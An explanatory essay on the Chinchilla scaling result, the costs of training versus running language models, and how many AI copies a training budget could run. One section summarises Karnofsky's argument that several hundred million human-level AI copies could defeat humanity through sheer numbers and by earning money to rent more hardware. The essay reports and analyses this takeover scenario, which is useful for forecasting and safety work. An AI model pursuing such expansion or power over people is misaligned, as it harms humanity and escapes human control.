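# Smaller compute-optimal models and the expected cost of running many AI copies

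## What it costs to train a language model and to run one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. The developer pays first to train the model, in a single run that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and then to run it for as long as anyone uses it. Running it costs very little per word, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, observes that running a widely used model often ends up costing far more than training it did.

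Forecasts about advanced AI depend on how the cost of training a model compares with the cost of running it. Once a developer has trained a very capable model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once. The number of copies depends on what each one costs to run. In March 2022, the AI company DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Because smaller models are cheaper to run, this finding changed the number of copies one should expect. It also mattered for how easily models spread, whether one could be stolen, and what safety researchers outside the big companies could do with them.

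### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A model consists of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that the program multiplies and adds to predict what comes next in a text. "Size" here always means the number of parameters, N. Text goes in as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. D is the number of tokens in the training text.

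During training, the model predicts each next token, and the program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. It can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more useful model. The blog post *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) cites two models from Google's PaLM 2 report that were trained with the same amount of computation. The one with 9.5 billion parameters reached the lower loss, but the one with 16.1 billion did better on tests of ability.

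Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second, but training runs reach only part of that speed. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* gives a small example in which 64 H100s run for a week at half their rated speed, performing about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP and costing $43,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

### Why training costs 6ND and running costs 2N per token

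Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication. For each token, the program multiplies each parameter once by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. With two operations per parameter, passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP. This computation, the forward pass, is all that running a trained model requires.

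Training also requires a backward pass. To adjust the parameters, the program calculates how a small change in each one would have changed the loss, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications, each about the same size as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other calculates the error for the previous layer. For a model with N parameters, the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token and the forward pass about 2N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

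Kaplan and colleagues introduced this way of counting, and it has held up reasonably well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The gap is wider for DeepMind's much larger Gopher, where the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP and DeepMind's own count is 6.3 × 10²³. An error of about a quarter is tolerable in this subject because other quantities are uncertain by a factor of ten.

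### What one training budget buys

Suppose a developer took all the computation that went into training a model and spent it on running the model instead. How many tokens would it produce? Training took 6ND, each token of running takes 2N, and

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

Training a model on one token takes as much compute as running it on three, whatever the model's size, because doubling the parameters doubles both amounts. The number of tokens a model could process with its training compute therefore depends only on how much text it was trained on. The model sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues; the rest follows from the two rules.

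| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Running cost per token, 2N (FLOP) | Tokens the budget buys, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 trillion |

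GPT-3 and Gopher differ a good deal in size, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens of text, and the compute used to train each model could run it on 0.9 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took only slightly more compute to train than Gopher, and that compute could run Chinchilla on nearly five times as many tokens.

Model size (N) still indirectly affects how many tokens the training compute could generate, through the amount of training text (D). With a fixed amount of training compute, a smaller N leaves room for a larger D, which is how Chinchilla came to be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If developers instead increase D in step with N, the compute used to train larger models could generate more tokens. The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* draws the same conclusion, that the more compute a training run uses, the more copies the same chips can run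 afterwards. It also calculates that if training took T seconds, the same chips can then produce 3D/T tokens per second. For a model like Chinchilla, a 90-day run would mean about 540,000 tokens per second.

### Active parameters, total parameters and the size of the file

In the models described so far, every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models have a different design, the mixture of experts. In each layer, many small blocks of parameters (the experts) replace one large block, and a router picks only a few of them to process each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts them as the parameters shared by all tokens, mainly those for attention, plus the total expert parameters multiplied by the fraction of experts chosen. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly published model, has 47 billion parameters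 in total and about 13 billion active, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

In the 6ND and 2N rules, N counts only the active parameters. It appears in both rules, so it cancels as before and the ratio is still 3D. The total number of parameters still matters because any of the experts may be needed for the next token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the parameters have to be in memory even though few are used at any moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. By the 2N rule, V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, less than Chinchilla, though it has 23 times as many parameters in total. Even with the experts stored at half a byte per parameter, the model's file is about 800 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten H100s before it serves any users.

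Those half-byte parameters are an example of reduced numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the common 16 shrinks the file and the memory traffic in proportion, but it also makes each number coarser. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the extreme lower bound at 2 bits in its explainer *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller*.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains part of the larger one's ability and costs less to run. When CSET wrote, it was still an open question how much of the larger model's breadth the small model keeps.

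### What the count of operations leaves out

The 2N rule counts only the computation that involves parameters. A transformer also uses attention to relate each new token to all the earlier ones in its context (the text available to it), which takes more compute as the context grows. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction of the parameter computation equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). For a width of 10,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, that is under 1 percent, which is small enough to ignore. Erdil's formula for a token at the far end of a long input gives double that fraction. At the same width, attention then matches the parameter computation at about 60,000 tokens and is some 17 times larger at a million tokens. These figures are for a plain transformer, and developers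 have been redesigning attention to reduce this computation. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the FLOP of its earlier V3.2 and 10 percent of the stored context, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

Memory is the larger omission. To produce a token, a chip must first fetch the parameters from its memory. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, on a single H100. Fetching 16 gigabytes takes about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic units would stand idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators therefore process many users' tokens together in a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. In Erdil's simplest model, the time for one step is the larger of two quantities:

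pN/B (fetching) and 2Nb/C (arithmetic),

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of users in the batch and C the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The two are equal when b = pC/2B, which is roughly 300 on an H100. Reiner Pope (2026), in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip company MatX, arrives at the same 300 for most chips. For a mixture of experts he multiplies it by the ratio of total to chosen experts, which gives some 2,400 for DeepSeek's design. Without batching, he estimates, the cost per token can be a thousand times worse.

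The figure of 2N operations per token is a good guide to the cost of running a copy only when hundreds or thousands of others share its hardware. Running one copy alone costs much more per token. Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading stored context, because each user has their own and the chip must fetch every one. Pope suspects this is why Google charged 50 percent more for Gemini 3.1 inputs above 200,000 tokens.

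Chips are usually less efficient when generating text than when training, and Pope's rough guess is that they are 30 percent as efficient. On that estimate, the compute used for training could generate about 0.9D tokens, rather than the 3D implied by counting operations alone. DeepSeek's figures from early 2025 are consistent with a pessimistic view. The Decoder reported that a machine with eight Nvidia H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens per second. With 37 billion active parameters, that is around 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a seventh of what the chips can do at 16-bit precision. Demand also drops at night, so DeepSeek moved unused machines to research and training.

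The price of using a language model is a poor guide to the cost of running it. DeepSeek estimated that serving its models for one day cost $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and that the same traffic would have brought in $562,027 at list prices. Its actual revenue was substantially lower, the company cautioned, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Margins seem thinner where several firms compete to serve the same open model. Erdil finds that prices for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 are less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A forecast that infers computation from prices could easily be off by a factor of six.

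### Copies, copy-years and speed

Here, a copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. Copies in the same batch share one set of parameters in memory and differ only in their contexts. A copy-year is one copy running continuously for a year at a stated speed.

A count of AI copies has to include their speed, because the hardware fixes only the total number of tokens per second. The 540,000 tokens per second in the Chinchilla example could run 54,000 copies at 10 tokens per second or 5,400 copies at 100. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives the speed it assumes, converting 23 million tokens per second into about 500,000 streams of 50 tokens per second each. At that speed, one copy produces 1.6 billion tokens in a year, so the compute used to train Chinchilla could run it for about 2,700 copy-years, and the compute used to train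 Gopher could run it for about 570. These figures assume that the hardware is never idle.

The old standard for a reasonable speed was human reading speed, about 10 tokens per second, according to Epoch AI's web summary of *Inference Economics of Language Models*. DeepSeek's users were getting 20 to 22 in early 2025. The maximum speed depends on the model's size, because a large model has to be spread over many chips, which lose time waiting for one another's results. For H100s and short contexts, Erdil calculates a maximum of 966 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, 234 for one with 70 billion and 86 for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of model size, so copies of a model a quarter as large can run about twice as fast, and they are also cheaper to run.

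Running the same model faster also costs more, mainly because it requires smaller batches. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Pope's lecture, mentions coding assistants that offer 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. If that price is per token, running one fast copy for an hour costs as much as running a slow one for fifteen hours.

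## The 2022 finding that large models had been trained on too little text

Model size affects both the price and the speed of a copy, and from 2020 developers had a published rule for choosing it. Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best size grew as a power of the budget, N ∝ C^0.73. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Larger models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a low loss that used the least compute was to train a very large model and stop long before its loss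 leveled off.

They also saw that the rule would eventually fail. To keep a growing model from overfitting (fitting the quirks of its training text), they calculated that the text had to grow as C^0.54, but under their rule it grew only as C^0.26. They estimated that the rule would break down at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Developers kept building larger models without training them on more text. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but like GPT-3 and Gopher it was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Even under Kaplan's rule, a model three times the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on about 50% more text.

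The field as a whole favored model size less heavily than Kaplan's rule recommended. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, fitted trends to 45 language models published between 2018 and 2022, and found that model size roughly tripled each year while training text grew 2.3-fold. If developers had followed Kaplan's rule with the same compute, model size would have grown about 4-fold each year and training text about 1.7-fold.

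### DeepMind's 400 training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best combination of model size and training tokens for a given amount of compute. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

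In another method, the fixed-compute curve, researchers choose a compute budget, train models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows, and plot the loss against model size. The result is a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small to make good use of all their text, and models on the right are so large that the budget runs out before they have trained on enough. The bottom of the U is the compute-optimal size. DeepMind did this for nine budgets and drew a line through the nine lowest points, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Researchers usually find each lowest point by fitting a parabola, which only approximates the true curve. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), this shortcut produces systematic errors even in noise-free simulated data, and poorly chosen experiments make the errors worse when researchers extrapolate to larger budgets.

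The remaining method was to fit a formula for the loss to all the runs at once:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having seen too little text. To find the best mix for a budget, substitute D = C/6N and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. That happens when

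αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

If α and β are similar, the two kinds of extra loss are about equal in the best model. The best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). DeepMind's fit gave an exponent of 0.46, so all three methods gave exponents far below Kaplan's 0.73.

An exponent of one half means that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on 3.2 times as much text. In the range DeepMind studied, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the large models of the time had been trained on too little text. A model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on, and one of Gopher's size needed 5.9 trillion. A 520-billion-parameter model would make sense only for a developer with 60 times Gopher's training compute.

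DeepMind repeated the fixed-compute experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. It also compared the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP by training a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommended, and one of 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The models in these experiments were all much smaller than the leading models. To test their findings at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Their methods put the best size for that much compute at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's size, and trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

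| Test | Content | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, answered from memory | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |

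Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Its average MMLU score also beat the 63.4 percent that a group of competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Megatron-Turing, which was over seven times larger, beat Chinchilla on only one of the four common-sense tests for which DeepMind had both models' scores.

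Some of this gap has causes other than the better mix of size and text. Chinchilla was trained on much more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. DeepMind warned about this for the tests of text prediction and put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU. The company also trained Chinchilla differently from the larger model, using a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and keeping a more precise copy of the parameters. The new method clearly did better than the old one when DeepMind compared them on a model with 680 million parameters. The company also compared only one pair of large models, with nothing in between. Still, Chinchilla did better on almost all the tests at a quarter of the size, and the optimiser probably doesn't account for all of that.

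Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla's smaller size also reduced its memory footprint and inference cost. At two bytes each, Gopher's parameters take up 560 gigabytes and fill the memory of seven H100 chips, while Chinchilla's take up 140 gigabytes and fit on two.

### Epoch AI's correction of the formula

The three methods didn't quite agree. The gap between exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 matters more as scale grows, and at Chinchilla's budget the fitted formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind hadn't published its data, so the Epoch AI team recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading the size and compute from each dot's position and the loss from its colour.

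The published formula fitted these points badly. DeepMind also gave an impossibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required some 600,000 training runs. The cause was that DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse.

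| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.45 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

With the corrected values, the formula agrees with the other two methods. For Gopher's budget it gives about 70 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the figures for Chinchilla, whereas the original values give about 40 billion parameters. The correction therefore left the practical advice unchanged and mostly removed a reason to doubt it. The individual coefficients are still imprecise. For example, the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of its value.

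A later check also supported the advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed from those implied by the listed model dimensions by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the formula using three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Deliberately distorting the counts could make the ratio change with scale, but only if the errors were large and differed between small and large models.

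What the correction did change is the estimate of how much a model loses by reading too little. Putting both models into the two versions of the formula gives the following extra losses, on top of E:

| Model | From limited size, original fit | From limited text, original fit | From limited size, corrected fit | From limited text, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
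| Chinchilla | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Under both the original and corrected fits, Gopher was trained on too little text. Chinchilla was also trained on too little under the original fit, but under the corrected fit its size and amount of training text were well balanced.

### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

DeepMind's own explanation concerned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, so that the last steps make only small adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues planned nearly all their runs for the same length, about 131 billion tokens, and estimated what a shorter run would achieve from the loss partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned for the shorter length would have reached a lower loss, so this method made short runs look worse than they were.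 The best run on a small budget is short, so the error would have made it seem better to train a smaller model for longer. The best model size would then appear to grow too steeply with budget.

It's a neat explanation and it spread widely, but later experiments contradict it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's setup and then removed its peculiarities one at a time, in over 900 training runs. They began with an exponent of 0.84 on their main dataset. (Kaplan's own measurement was 0.88, which became 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.)

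Porian and colleagues got the largest change by counting the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan's count had omitted this layer, which matters little in a big model but accounts for most of the computation in the smallest ones. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. They then shortened the warmup, which had lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run, longer than the entire ideal training run for the smallest models. This lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, lowered it only slightly more, to 0.57. Finally, they tuned the batch size and other optimiser settings separately for each model size and reached 0.50, DeepMind's result. They didn't lower the learning rate during training in that last experiment.

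In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started with DeepMind's formula and worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if it were true. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. This table is a negligible part of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters but can be most of a very small one. When Pearce and Song counted parameters the same way for models of the sizes Kaplan used, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though DeepMind's formula has an exponent of about one half. They too found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference, in tests on models of up to 4.6 million parameters.

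The two explanations overlap and differ mainly over the warmup, which Pearce and Song didn't examine. Porian's largest model had only 901 million parameters, but extrapolating from those runs to Chinchilla's budget gives a model within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size. DeepMind's rule seems to have been right, though its explanation of why the earlier rule failed seems to have been wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of that explanation, tracing the error to measurements taken early in unfinished training runs.

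### The effect on running costs

The compute used to train Chinchilla would be enough to generate 4.2 trillion tokens with it. The equivalent figure for Gopher, based on Gopher's own training compute, is 0.9 trillion. Chinchilla's smaller size accounts for a factor of four in that difference, and the small remainder comes from its slightly larger training compute.

That comparison understates the saving, because Chinchilla was also the better model. By the corrected formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about 47 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion training tokens. Training would have taken half as much compute as Gopher's, and generating each token would have taken a sixth as much. For GPT-3, the same calculation gives a model of about 41 billion parameters, which would take roughly a quarter as much compute to run as GPT-3.

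The new rule also changed what to expect from larger training budgets. The number of tokens a model can generate with as much compute as its training used grows only in proportion to its training text. Under Kaplan's rule, a training budget a thousand times larger would therefore yield only about six times as many tokens, because nearly all the extra compute went into making the model bigger. Under DeepMind's rule, it would yield about 32 times as many. A forecaster who expected a very large training run to produce a model too expensive to run widely would have had to reconsider.

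Even the new rule for choosing a model's size leaves out running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use saves money overall by training an even smaller model.

### First reactions on the alignment forums

The point about running costs came up early on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One explanation of DeepMind's paper there predicted that the cost of running a model of a given quality would fall at least threefold, which is on the cautious side of the figures above. It also predicted that nobody would have reason to build a larger language model for at least a few years, since a trillion parameters called for 200 times the compute of Gopher. (Mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro have since passed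 a trillion parameters in total, though not in active ones.)

In the July 2022 essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that data had become the limit on language models. More text would help enormously, more parameters would help very little, and most of the recent landmark models were wastefully big. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the essay, several research papers and some of Epoch AI's own work relied on DeepMind's faulty coefficients. With the corrected values, the essay's argument still holds for Gopher, but less strongly. Unlimited text would have lowered Gopher's loss by 0.13, compared with 0.22 under the original fit. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected values imply that more parameters would help about as much as more text.

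In September 2022 Nardo listed eight ways in which the finding should change forecasts of AI, most of which involve the supply of text. Nostalgebraist had estimated that the public internet held 3.2 trillion useful tokens. If that was right, developers who followed the new rule would run out in December 2023, about a year and a half sooner than on the old trend. After that, companies and governments with private text would have the advantage. Because they are few and know one another, they might find it easier to agree on rules. AI would improve fastest at tasks with plenty of text, and Nardo worried that this favoured research on making AI more capable over research on making it safe, which has a far smaller literature.

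Developers could improve their models immediately by changing the balance between model size and training data, which suggested that advanced AI would come sooner. But DeepMind's formula predicts higher losses than Kaplan's for very large models, which suggested it would come later, though Nardo doubted that the two formulas could be compared at that scale. For forecasts that match AI systems to the human brain, the effect on timing depended on whether they matched parameters or training data. Nardo also took the new rule as evidence that language models learn real regularities and don't merely memorise.

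The most disputed item concerned future inventions. Nardo argued that because language models need far more text than people do, there must be room for better learning methods, so progress would be faster than expected. He compared this to learning that a runner with a good halfway time has her shoelaces untied, which should make one expect a faster finish. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, whereas everyone knows how to tie shoelaces. The objection merits some weight because research can stall for a long time on a known flaw, though researchers do at least know where to look.

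None of the eight items mentions the cost of running a model, although the figures needed to estimate it were available. In a footnote, Nardo calculated that Google had wasted about three quarters of the compute it spent on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, or about $9 million out of $12 million. A 45-billion-parameter model trained on three times as much text would have reached the same loss. With Epoch AI's corrected coefficients and Nardo's other inputs, the waste falls to about half, and the better model has about 94 billion parameters. Nardo counted only the money saved in training, but the 45-billion-parameter model would also have cost a twelfth as much as PaLM for every token it produced, and the 94-billion-parameter model about a sixth as much.

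## How many copies the training computers could run

To forecast the number of copies, researchers have to estimate how much computing power it will take to run an AI that nobody has built yet. Some base their estimates on the human brain. Others calculate them from the size of model that a training budget should produce, and only these estimates depend on DeepMind's finding.

### A running cost taken from the brain

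In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, tried to predict when anyone could afford to train transformative AI. This means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such system existed to measure, so she assumed that it would need about as much computation as a human brain, adjusted for how well engineers build things compared with evolution.

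Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, based largely on the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and how often they fire. Adjusting this figure for an AI is a judgment call. Human inventions tend to be 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient than their counterparts in nature, which suggests a higher figure, but an AI wouldn't need all the skills that people once needed to survive in the wild. Cotra settled on ten times the brain estimate, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (the running time that corresponds to one second of human thought), with very wide error bars.

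Cotra estimated the model's size from the computation needed to run it. Each parameter typically takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the model runs, and the model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second to keep pace with people. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, and the quickest react in a tenth of a second. Her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

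The training compute is then

F × H × KP^α,

where F is the running cost per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, with α at about 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is the length of one example in subjective seconds. It might be one second for predicting the next word, but years for a skill whose results take years to appear. Depending on H, Cotra's median training compute ranges from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

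Dividing by F gives a running time of H × KP^α, which is the total length of all the training examples. On this method, then, a training budget can run the model for that length of time. Forecasts of huge numbers of copies follow from these models' slow learning. A person can learn a profession from about thirty years of experience. If an AI could do the same, the rule that training on one token takes as much computation as running on three would allow only about ninety copy-years. Cotra considered the possibility that training would take only about as much computation as a brain performs in growing up. She gave this a 5 percent probability, because if it were true, someone should already have been able to afford transformative AI, or nearly so.

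### Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, turned her figures into a population in June 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes is his blog). Well-known arguments that AI could overpower humanity had relied on an AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argued that AIs with merely human abilities could do it through numbers and resources. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

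10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

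Karnofsky assumed that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a hundredth of Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁶ for the AI. Cold Takes describes his figure as about a tenth of her central estimate, which is true of her estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 10³⁰ FLOP would run only 3 million copy-years. Karnofsky also wrote that Cotra's central assumptions would have given him more copies, because they call for much more training compute. This holds for most of her range of training compute. The top of the range, 10³⁸ FLOP, would run about 300 trillion copy-years, but the bottom, 10³¹ FLOP, would run about 32 million, a tenth of his total.

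Karnofsky published three months after DeepMind, but his calculation doesn't use the Chinchilla result. He would have got the same 300 million if every developer had kept following Kaplan's rule.

### Why cheaper models made the forecast longer

Because Cotra's forecast fixes in advance how much compute the model needs to run, DeepMind's result would move the forecast a few years later. Readers on the forums noticed soon after DeepMind's paper came out that this was odd, since the paper showed developers how to get a better model for the same money, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. The delay comes from the amount of training data. Cotra had assumed that it grows as P^0.8, whereas DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to P. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of 2022, this means ten times as much data as she assumed, and so ten times as much training compute.

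This happens because Cotra's method sets a threshold for how much compute a model uses to run. As one commenter observed, a model that uses less doesn't meet the forecast's condition, however good it is. The extra data would also multiply the number of copies by ten, because the method sets the running time equal to the length of training.

When Cotra updated her forecasts in 2022, she agreed that under her method DeepMind's result meant training would need more data than she had thought. A reader objected that developers could still use the old way of training, so a better one could only bring advanced AI sooner. Another replied that the new rule raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized model but lowers the compute needed to reach a particular loss. The objection seems right about when advanced AI will arrive, and it exposes the assumption that human-level AI must take as much compute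 to run as a brain.

An animal can't double the amount it learns from without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. If data is that hard for animals to get, evolution may have given them larger brains than would be compute-optimal in DeepMind's sense, and a smaller AI trained on far more data might match them. That AI would take less compute to run, so the training computers could run more copies.

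Other commenters disputed this. One pointed out that brains aren't blank at birth. If evolution counts as part of their training, the data was vast while brain size was tightly limited, which suggests that brains are too small for their training data. Another argued that a large model learns faster from new experience than a small one with the same current abilities, and that general intelligence requires fast learning. Neither side could quantify the effect, so the running cost remains about as uncertain as Cotra's wide error bars already made it.

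### Counting copies from compute-optimal training

The calculation based on DeepMind's rule needs no estimate of the brain. A developer who trains on 20 tokens per parameter has D = 20N, so the training compute is

C = 6ND = 120N²,

and the model has √(C/120) parameters. The same compute can run it on 3D tokens, which is 60N. Substituting for N gives

60 × √(C/120) = √(30C).

For Chinchilla's budget the formula gives 4.2 trillion tokens, as it should. Larger budgets give the following:

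| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens the budget buys | Copy-years at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 4.2 trillion | 13,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 55 trillion | 170,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 9 trillion | 550 trillion | 1.7 million |
| 10³⁰ | 91 trillion | 5,500 trillion | 17 million |

With a budget a hundred times larger, each token costs ten times as much, but the developer can still afford ten times as many.

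At Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP, the formula gives 170 million copy-years if each copy produces one token per second and 17 million if each produces ten. The higher figure is similar to his 300 million only by coincidence. A model with 91 trillion parameters needs 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, so running it at one token per second takes close to the amount of compute he assumed. One token per second is slow for a person. At Cotra's reading speed of 4 words per second, or about five tokens, the figure is 33 million.

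All these numbers are based only on operation counts. If chips are 30 percent as efficient at generating text as at training, as Pope roughly guessed, the 17 million copy-years fall to about 5 million.

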